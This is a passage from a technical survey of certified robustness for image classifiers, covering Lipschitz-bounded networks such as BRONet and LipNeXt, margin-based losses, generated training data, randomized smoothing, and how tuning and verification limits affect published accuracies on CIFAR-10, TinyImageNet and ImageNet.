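If V has one column, W reverses that direction and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If V has n columns, W reverses every direction they span. V can have far fewer columns than W, so the only matrix to invert is small, and no series has to be truncated. The drawback is that one BRO layer can only reflect, so a quarter turn in two dimensions, for instance, takes two layers.

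BRO improved the efficiency of orthogonal layers more than their accuracy. Before the change of loss described below, the 68-million-parameter BRONet had the same 81.0% clean accuracy as LiResNet, and its certified accuracy was 0.4 points higher at 36/255. Lai and colleagues also compared three orthogonal layers in the same network on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was 48.5% with SOC, 49.6% with LOT (a 2022 design that uses a matrix square root) and 49.7% with BRO. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 35.5% to 36.7%. Like Trockman and Kolter's comparison, this suggests that the choice among good orthogonal layers changes accuracy by about a point.

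### Losses that trade clean accuracy for margin

In a 1-Lipschitz network, an image's margin cannot exceed √2 times its distance from the nearest point that the network assigns to another class. Moving the boundary away from one image to enlarge its margin may move the boundary past a neighbouring image from a different class. The training loss determines the outcome of such conflicts.

An early choice was the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches a target and grows linearly as the margin falls below it. Trockman and Kolter set the target at 0.71, the margin needed to certify a radius of 0.5, although they tested at a radius of 36/255, which requires a margin of only 0.20. They confirmed an earlier finding that the hinge loss worked better than cross-entropy.

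Prach and Lampert instead modified cross-entropy (CE) with an offset m and a temperature t:

loss = t · CE(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y)

Here y is the correct class and e_y is a vector with 1 for that class and 0 for the others, so the formula subtracts m only from the correct class's score. Typically m is √2·L·ε, the margin needed to certify the target radius ε. The network must then classify the image correctly even after this subtraction.

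The temperature controls which images most influence training. In a two-class example with an offset of 0.2, suppose one image already has a margin of 0.3 and another is misclassified, with its correct class trailing by 0.1. At t = 0.05, the loss pushes up the misclassified image's margin about eight times as hard as the other's. At t = 1, the ratio is only 1.2, so much of the training goes into widening margins that are already sufficient for the target radius. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures therefore raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy.

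EMMA, the loss that Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced with LiResNet, replaces the fixed offset with one that varies by image during training. Lai and colleagues describe an adjustment to the score of every wrong class, whereas Brau and colleagues describe an offset that depends on the runner-up class. On either account, the purpose is to require a margin against the classes that the network might mistake a particular image for.

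Singla and colleagues had earlier added a term to cross-entropy that rewards larger margins without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that this wastes capacity. They prove that a small Lipschitz constant limits how far training can reduce a loss based on margins, so the network cannot have large margins everywhere. Their logit annealing loss reduces the weight of images that are already safe:

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · ln p

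where p is the probability of the correct class after an offset and a temperature T, as in Prach and Lampert's loss. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its cross-entropy loss, while one with p = 0.3 keeps 49%.

The effect on BRONet was small and depended on the radius:

| Network | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 37 million parameters | Without annealing | 80.5% | 68.9% | 56.3% | 42.7% |
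| BRONet, 37 million parameters | With annealing | 81.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 40.7% |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | Without annealing | 81.0% | 70.2% | 57.1% | 43.0% |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | With annealing | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |

Annealing improved clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 but reduced certified accuracy at 108/255, as one would expect from a loss that stops enlarging the widest margins.

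### MNIST at radius 1.58

On MNIST, GloRo had 97.0% clean accuracy and 62.8% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.58, where a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 2.23. An undefended network of the same design had 99.0% clean accuracy, two points higher. GloRo's accuracy under a PGD attack was 81.9%, so a better proof might raise its certified accuracy by up to 19 points. Among earlier methods, BCOP had 98.8% clean and 56.7% certified accuracy, and the convex relaxation had 88.1% and 44.5%. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined GloRo's loss with a separate, tighter bound for each image. They reached 96.29% clean and 55.79% certified accuracy, and each training epoch took five times as long as GloRo's. Fazlyab and colleagues reported improved results on MNIST in 2023, so 62.8% may no longer be the record.

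### CIFAR-10 from 2021 to 2026

The table lists results obtained without extra training data. Except for GloRo's, the figures come from comparisons by Lai and colleagues and in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). CPL is a forerunner of SLL that uses a simpler scaling factor. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts of the image and keeps its matrices orthogonal during updates.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
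|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GloRo | – | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – |
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| 2021 | SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| 2022 | CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| 2022 | SOC, refined | 40 million | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 38.1% |
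| 2023 | SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| 2025 | BRONet, with annealing | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Clean accuracy rose by 10.4 points from Cayley to the larger LipNeXt, and certified accuracy also rose, by 11 to 12 points at every radius. The clean-accuracy gap to the best undefended network, which reaches 99.50%, fell from 24.9 points to 14.5, a reduction of 42%. A year earlier, BRONet had closed 28% of the original gap. These percentages are rough because the undefended network may have used extra data. Most of these designs also have no published undefended counterpart, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the Lipschitz constraint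 and how much from weaker architectures.

Model size varies much more here than in the ℓ∞ results, most of which come from CNN7. At about the same size as BRONet, LipNeXt had almost identical clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy mainly at the larger radii. The larger LipNeXt, with four times as many parameters, was 3.5 points more accurate on clean images. Size alone does not ensure high clean accuracy, since CPL has nearly as many parameters as the larger LipNeXt and is 6.5 points less accurate on clean images.

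### The choice of margin

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Its clean accuracy is 5.5 points lower than that of LOT, which is from the same year but is a much smaller network. The two have almost the same certified accuracy at 36/255, but AOL's is 12.7 points higher at 108/255. From radius zero to 108/255, accuracy falls by 40.8 points for LOT and only 22.6 for AOL.

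Hu and colleagues remark that AOL achieves its result at the largest radius by sacrificing substantial clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the other radii. The claim about certified accuracy is true only in comparison with newer networks. In 2022, AOL's certified accuracy of 56.4% at 72/255 was the best in the table by almost four points, and LiResNet did not surpass it two years later.

Much of AOL's unusual profile probably comes from its loss, whose offset and temperature can be set to favour wide margins. Trockman and Kolter found a milder version of the same trade-off without changing the layer or architecture. When they lowered their Cayley network's Lipschitz bound from 1 to 0.85, clean accuracy fell from 75.33% to 74.35% and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 59.16% to 59.99%.

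The clean accuracy lost to an ℓ2 certificate therefore depends on the radius the designer wants to certify. AOL's clean accuracy is 27.9 points below the 99.50% baseline, and the larger LipNeXt's is 14.5 points below. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt also certifies 9.2 points more of the images than AOL, so there is no reason to accept AOL's larger gap. At 108/255, AOL certifies 5.7 points more than LipNeXt in exchange for its lower clean accuracy.

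Wide ℓ2 margins also give some protection against ℓ∞ perturbations. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes no value by more than 1.95/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 108/255, so AOL's certified accuracy of 49.0% at that ℓ2 radius also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. CC-Dist, which De Palma trained specifically for ℓ∞, has a certified accuracy of 64.43% at the slightly larger radius of 2/255 and a clean accuracy ten points higher than AOL's, so the guarantee converted from ℓ2 is a poor substitute.

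The two LipNeXt networks differ in a similar way to LOT and AOL, although their designers did not target different radii. The larger one is better on clean images and at 36/255, but 0.4 points worse at 72/255 and 2.6 points worse at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's margins keep growing on the training images but shrink on new ones. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few for a network of this size to learn wide margins that carry over to the test set.

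## Generated data and larger models under ℓ2 perturbations

LiResNet and BRONet, the most accurate Lipschitz-bounded networks before 2026, have fewer than 100 million parameters. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues trained versions of LipNeXt with 512 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and two billion on ImageNet. They added generated images when training the largest CIFAR-10 networks to reduce robust overfitting.

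### How LipNeXt grew to two billion parameters

Earlier orthogonal layers, such as Cayley and BRO, compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights. They repeat the calculation at every training step, and training also has to pass gradients back through it. LipNeXt has no unconstrained weights behind its orthogonal matrices. Training adjusts each matrix X directly, by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix:

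X_new = X · exp(Δ)

Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix derived from the gradient. Its exponential is orthogonal, as in SOC, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. The orthogonal matrices form a manifold, a kind of curved surface within the space of all matrices. The multiplication moves along this surface, which an ordinary gradient step would leave.

An exact matrix exponential is slow to compute, but large networks need small learning rates (around 0.001), so Δ is usually tiny and the first few terms of the series are enough. For the smallest updates, Hu and colleagues use

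exp(Δ) ≈ I + Δ + Δ²/2

If Δ stands for a rotation by 0.01 radians, this shortcut stretches vectors by about one part in 800 million. These errors add up over many steps, so once per epoch the method replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. Without that correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. Each update takes at most five extra matrix multiplications.

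This procedure works on matrices but not on convolution filters, and Brau and colleagues describe extending it to filters as an open problem. LipNeXt therefore needs another way to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wraparound at the image's edges, preserves the length of every input only if its filter has exactly one non-zero value, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and, if the value is −1, reverse its sign. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels does not preserve length, because it would erase a fine striped pattern.

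Each LipNeXt block shifts a sixteenth of its channels up by one pixel and equal shares down, left and right, leaving the other three quarters in place. One orthogonal matrix determines which combinations of channels move, and a second mixes the channels afterwards. The activation function then takes the absolute value of three quarters of them. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0%, possibly because this discarded information about where features had been.

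Almost all of LipNeXt's parameters are in the two square matrices of each block. With 32 blocks and 4,096 channels, the network has about a billion parameters (2 × 32 × 4,096²). On ImageNet, it took 8.9 minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet less than a tenth of its size. BRONet computes its convolutions with Fourier transforms, which need complex numbers, whereas LipNeXt uses ordinary matrix multiplications and can run them in low-precision arithmetic.

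Transformers are the usual choice for networks this large, but they are hard to certify. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so no fixed Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, as Brau and colleagues explain.

### CIFAR-10 with generated data

The BRO result with generated data comes from Lai and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
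|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRO | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated data helped most at the largest radius, where it added about 12 points of certified accuracy to both BRO and LipNeXt. It added 5.6 points of clean accuracy for BRO and 3.2 for LipNeXt. One would expect this pattern if the networks had been overfitting.

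With generated data, the type of layer makes little difference to accuracy. Lai and colleagues also tested six older types, and networks using them reached 85.4% to 86.7% clean accuracy and 76.4% to 78.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. Networks with Cayley layers, which date from 2021, came within 0.6 points of those with BRO layers on both measures. The original Cayley network was 7.0 and 9.2 points behind BRONet, so most of that difference must have come from the rest of the design and the training.

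Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Certified accuracy rose by 2.5 points at 36/255, 0.6 at 72/255 and 0.9 at 108/255, so most of the additional correct predictions had margins too narrow to certify at the two larger radii.

LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is 6.8 points below that of the best undefended network, which reaches 99.50%. Without generated data, the smallest gap was 14.5 points. LipNeXt is also within three points of the 95.54% clean accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 that leads RobustBench at ℓ2 radius 0.5 (about 128/255). The two networks differ much more in robustness. The WideResNet had 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 128/255, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255. Some of that difference may be because LipNeXt is more robust than its Lipschitz bound can prove.

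The 92.7% figure needs some caution because Hu and colleagues give one result per network, with no measure of variation between runs, and the gains from doubling the network are uneven. On CIFAR-100, doubling it raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.0. Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial explains LipNeXt's design but does not retest it.

### What more data buys

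Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how much certified accuracy depends on the amount of training data. They trained Lipschitz-bounded networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, scaling the number of epochs inversely with subset size so that every network received equal computation. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation on the same data also helped, but much less, and the gains soon levelled off.

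At that rate, ten more points take four times as many images, and twenty take sixteen times as many. If the number of epochs stays the same, the computation grows just as fast. These estimates are optimistic, because certified accuracy cannot exceed 100% and the curve flattens as it gets closer, as it had already begun to do on MNIST.

Generated images have raised certified accuracy by less than the rule predicts. For their 2024 version of LiResNet, some of LipNeXt's developers generated a million images in the style of CIFAR-10, which made the training set 21 times as large. That is 4.4 doublings, for which the rule predicts a gain of about 22 points. The network's certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 8.3 points, from 69.8% to 78.1%. Its accuracy was already fairly high, which may have limited the gain, and generated images may help less than real ones. In Prach and Lampert's own tests with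 up to a million generated images, the gains also eventually shrank when the network stayed the same size.

The million generated images for LiResNet depended on data from outside CIFAR-10, unlike those that Altstidl and colleagues used. According to Prach and Lampert, LiResNet's developers filtered the images with a model trained on 940 million images. LipNeXt uses generated data from the same 2024 work, so some of its accuracy may also depend on that outside data.

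Prach and Lampert also offer a reason why robustness should need so much data. They construct problems in which each example has many large features, each equal to +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to every combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can label every example correctly by reading the tiny feature. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, because the large features alone determine the label. But an attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule one combination at a time. With 22 large features there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and on the rest the classifier can only guess, whatever the training method.

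CIFAR-10 also has faint but useful features. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation, and removed the first 512, leaving only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what was left classified 85% of test images correctly, while a Lipschitz-bounded network certified about 9%, no better than guessing. Faint features can be only part of the explanation, because with the first 512 components alone, an ordinary network reached 91% clean accuracy and the Lipschitz-bounded one only 61% certified accuracy.

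Their last experiment includes an undefended network with the same architecture as the certified one, which most ℓ2 designs lack. They trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with a loss that divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. At t = 0, multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not favor wider margins.

| Setting | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
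|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The architecture can therefore reach 93.2% clean accuracy, and training it for certification lowers that by 16.4 points. No value of t gave good results on both measures. The network was large enough to be robust on the images it had seen, since a similar network trained without data augmentation was certifiably robust on almost all of CIFAR-10's training images, though it did much worse on the test set. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there is far more data, which fits LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10.

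### TinyImageNet and ImageNet

None of the ℓ2 networks below used generated data on TinyImageNet. Sandwich is a 2023 design that builds the activation function into each layer.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
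| BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

SLL already had more than a billion parameters in 2023 but has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, so a larger model helps only if its design can use the extra size. LipNeXt's larger version scores about three to four points higher than its smaller one at every radius, with no sign of the overfitting seen on CIFAR-10. The larger version's clean accuracy is 2.5 points below the undefended CNN7's 47.96%, but CNN7 is as weak a baseline here as it was for the ℓ∞ results.

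ImageNet gives a better idea of how much clean accuracy certified training loses, because the accuracy of undefended models on it is well established. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radius 36/255 and radius 1, the latter a common choice in work on randomized smoothing. LiResNet++ is the 2024 version of LiResNet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified, 1 |
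|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best undefended network reaches 91.00% on ImageNet. LipNeXt is 34.0 points below that at radius 36/255 and 50.0 points below it at radius 1. LiResNet was 45.4 and 72.2 points below, so LipNeXt has closed about a quarter of the first gap and almost a third of the second.

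Hu and colleagues report a 3% lead in certified accuracy for LipNeXt at 36/255, which is roughly its lead over BRONet without generated data. With generated data, the much smaller BRONet is only 0.5 points behind the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt and slightly ahead of the one-billion version. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still 4.7 points higher than that of BRONet with generated data, and generated data might improve LipNeXt further.

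To see how accuracy depends on size, Hu and colleagues trained more networks on a random 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for radius 1:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
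| 16 | 2,048 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |

At 32 layers, each doubling of the parameters adds two to three points of clean accuracy and just under two points of certified accuracy, and the gains do not shrink. Adding layers beyond 32 helps less. The depth results are less certain than they look because Hu and colleagues list the 128-layer network twice, with different accuracies. In the second listing, which compares networks with a billion parameters each, it has 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy. Both figures differ from the first listing by more than two points, about the reported gain from doubling the parameters.

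On all 1,000 classes, doubling the model from one billion to two billion parameters raised clean accuracy by only 0.8 points at radius 1 and 1.1 points at radius 36/255. At that rate, closing a 34-point gap would take about thirty more doublings, so relying on larger networks alone is not realistic.

### Randomized smoothing at nearby radii

Smoothing is far more accurate on ImageNet. The best versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reports 82.8% clean and 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and 77.1% and 54.3% at radius 1. The same classifier reaches 88.6% undefended, according to *DensePure* (2022), so the clean-accuracy gap at radius 0.5 is only 5.8 points. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and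 colleagues, 2025) reports 79% clean and 64% certified accuracy at radius 1 for a classifier trained on the denoiser's most damaging errors, but the test used only 100 images, so either figure could be off by several points. On CIFAR-10, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 80% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, compared with probably just over 70% for LipNeXt. However, smoothing gives a weaker guarantee and needs much more computation. Each proof has a small chance of being wrong, typically up to 0.1%, and takes 10,000 to 100,000 noisy evaluations per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026), standard smoothing with 10,000 evaluations took 14 seconds per image on one graphics processor,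 which would be about 39 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set.

### From ℓ2 proofs to ℓ∞ proofs

As the AOL example showed, an ℓ2 proof also covers some ℓ∞ perturbations. Changing each of d values by at most r gives an ℓ2 length of at most √d · r, so a proof at ℓ2 radius r₂ implies one at ℓ∞ radius

r∞ = r₂ / √d

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so the three standard ℓ2 radii cover ℓ∞ radii of about 0.65/255, 1.30/255 and 1.95/255. The last is close enough to 2/255 for a rough comparison with networks trained for ℓ∞:

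| Network | Generated data | ℓ∞ radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | No | 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| AD-CERT | No | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | No | 1.95/255 | 81.5% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 1.95/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The larger LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 11 points higher than CC-Dist's and also exceeds the undefended CNN7's 91.27%. Its certified accuracy is about nine points lower than CC-Dist's, and would probably be another point lower at exactly 2/255, judging by how fast it falls between the two larger ℓ2 radii. The larger LipNeXt may be the better choice for a user who cares most about clean accuracy and wants some certified robustness at this radius.

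That doesn't make ℓ2 training a better way to get ℓ∞ proofs. The larger LipNeXt was trained with generated data and has dozens of times as many parameters as a CNN7. The smaller one, trained only on CIFAR-10, has the same clean accuracy as CC-Dist, but its certified accuracy is 18.5 points lower. Converting an ℓ2 proof to an ℓ∞ one is wasteful because the ℓ2 proof must also cover many changes the ℓ∞ attacker can't make, such as changing a single value by 108/255. Converting the other way is worse, because an ℓ∞ proof at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255.

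TinyImageNet images have 12,288 values, so a classifier certified at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 is also certified at an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.97/255, just under the standard 1/255. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has 45.5% clean accuracy and 18.0% certified accuracy at that ℓ2 radius, while CC-Dist has 43.86% clean accuracy and 27.61% certified accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ radius. For a 224×224 ImageNet image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255.

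## How reliable the published accuracies are

In many comparisons between certified networks, the difference is only one or two percentage points. Tuning, luck and the time allowed for proofs can each change a published accuracy by that much. An error in the certifier can be more serious, because the reported figure may then include images that the network misclassifies under attack.

### Uneven tuning

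Researchers carefully tune the hyperparameters of a new method, such as the learning rate and the weight on interval bounds. For older methods, they usually quote the accuracies in the original papers, which often used different training schedules and verifiers. A new method can therefore look better than an old one just because it is better tuned.

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove this advantage. It trains the same CNN7 with every method and checks every network with the same verifier. They also corrected two errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which depends on the average and spread of the current batch of training images. When a batch was too large for memory, the programs processed it in parts and normalised each part by its own statistics. Programs also used different statistics for the ordinary loss and the robust loss, so the two losses were computed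 on slightly different networks. CTBENCH calculates the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout. Kaulen and colleagues report that the hyperparameter search took up to 250 evaluations.

The table shows what this did to the certified accuracy of IBP and MTL-IBP, in percentage points.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Change for IBP | Change for MTL-IBP | MTL-IBP's lead, published | MTL-IBP's lead, retuned |
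|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | +0.31 | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | +0.70 | +0.28 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +3.14 | +1.17 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +0.31 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +1.95 | +1.64 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The largest change was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.99%. MTL-IBP's lead shrank on every benchmark. It nearly disappeared on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but most of it remained on the other two. Uneven tuning therefore explained some of the apparent progress, but not all of it.

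CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy alone, so its results overstate how much clean accuracy a method has to give up. With this tuning, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 fell from 80.11% to 78.82%, which widened its gap to the undefended CNN7 from 11.16 points to 12.45.

### One network per method

Most papers report one network per method and benchmark, although every method can produce a range of networks with different balances of clean and certified accuracy. To compare these ranges, Kaulen and colleagues looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network matches on both measures and beats on at least one.

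Each method had three searches of 100 trials on each benchmark. In each search, a statistical model used the results so far to predict which settings would extend the Pareto front most. Networks were scored with fast, loose bounds during the search. A branch-and-bound verifier then checked a selection of the best networks, taking up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares each method's original result with a network from its new front.

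| Benchmark | Method | Clean, original | Certified, original | Clean, new | Certified, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 76.78% | 59.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 79.95% | 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
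| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% | 33.38% | 55.11% | 33.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% | 35.13% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 35.44% | 55.29% | 34.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% | 17.87% | 34.24% | 20.79% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% | 20.46% | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% | 26.09% | 39.80% | 30.45% |

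According to the paper's text, CROWN-IBP has nearly 6% more clean accuracy at 2/255, but the paper's table shows gains of 5.26 points in clean accuracy and 5.89 in certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, another MTL-IBP network reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, 2.19 and 2.94 points above the best earlier MTL-IBP figures. Its certified accuracy is also 2.48 points higher than AD-CERT's, with almost the same clean accuracy.

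The older methods improved partly because the search restored the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which later work had dropped. Gowal and colleagues' IBP loss gives this term a weight κ, but recent versions set κ to zero. In one of the new IBP networks for 2/255, κ was still 0.91 at the end of its schedule. This network has 75.26% clean and 54.29% certified accuracy, both higher than in the 2021 result. Its clean accuracy is 16.01 points below that of the undefended CNN7, compared with 24.43 points for the 2021 result, so about a third of IBP's published drop in clean accuracy at this radius came from poor settings.

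When Kaulen and colleagues retrained IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the published settings for 2/255, clean accuracy was within about half a point of the original figures, so the software does not explain the improvement.

Better tuning could also have produced much of CC-Dist's lead over earlier published networks. SABR dates from 2022 and uses no teacher, but at 2/255 its tuned network is 0.37 points above CC-Dist in clean accuracy and 0.32 points below it in certified accuracy. De Palma's experiments do show that a teacher helps when everything else stays the same, and similar tuning might improve CC-Dist too.

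At 8/255, tuning improved clean accuracy but hardly improved certified accuracy. Among the networks sampled from the new fronts, the highest certified accuracy was 35.74%, from an MTL-IBP network with 51.87% clean accuracy. Plain IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy with 50.98% clean accuracy. All four methods contributed networks to the combined front, and the differences between them were modest. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to have caused the stall at this radius.

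### Tuning on the test set

A test set is supposed to show how a network performs on images that played no part in its design. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in this field commonly choose hyperparameters using the test set. They cite Mao and colleagues as an example, and also used the test set to choose hyperparameters in their own main experiments so that the results would be comparable.

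To test the effect of tuning on the test set, the paper repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for choosing settings. The resulting fronts were worse than the test-tuned ones for every method at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. The paper shows the drop only in graphs, without giving numbers, but concludes that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated performance".

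Some of the drop may come from training on less data, if the networks tuned this way used only the remaining 80% of the images. Prach and Lampert estimate that Lipschitz-bounded networks gain five points of certified accuracy with each doubling of the data. At that rate, the loss would be about 1.6 points.

Random variation between training runs makes the problem worse. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts with three random seeds each, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and some networks no longer belonged on the front. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by that much, the highest-scoring one will be about 0.9 points above the average by chance. A larger search is more likely to find a lucky result, so some of the gains from 300 trials are probably due to chance.

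Tuning on the test set inflates both clean and certified accuracy, so certification seems to reduce clean accuracy less than it does. Such tuning probably inflates the undefended baseline's accuracy less, since ordinary training has fewer settings to adjust.

Comparisons between certified networks are more reliable than the accuracies themselves, because the networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six MNIST networks certified each test image at radius 0.3. All six failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 images. If their failures were independent, there would be practically no such images. A test set with more of these hard images would lower every network's score, so much of the change would cancel out when comparing them.

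### Time limits for proofs

An image counts as uncertified if branch and bound runs out of time before deciding whether it is robust, so certified accuracy can understate the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under attack. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network has 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% accuracy under attack, so unlimited time could add at most 3.28 points to its certified accuracy. For IBP the limit is 0.11 points.

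The certified accuracies at this radius depend heavily on branch and bound, the slow part of verification, which splits the problem into cases. Kaulen and colleagues also checked their retrained networks with CROWN alone, a faster method that bounds the outputs without splitting. It certified 53.21% of images for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR, which reverses the usual order. With branch and bound, the published figures for MTL-IBP and SABR are both about 63%.

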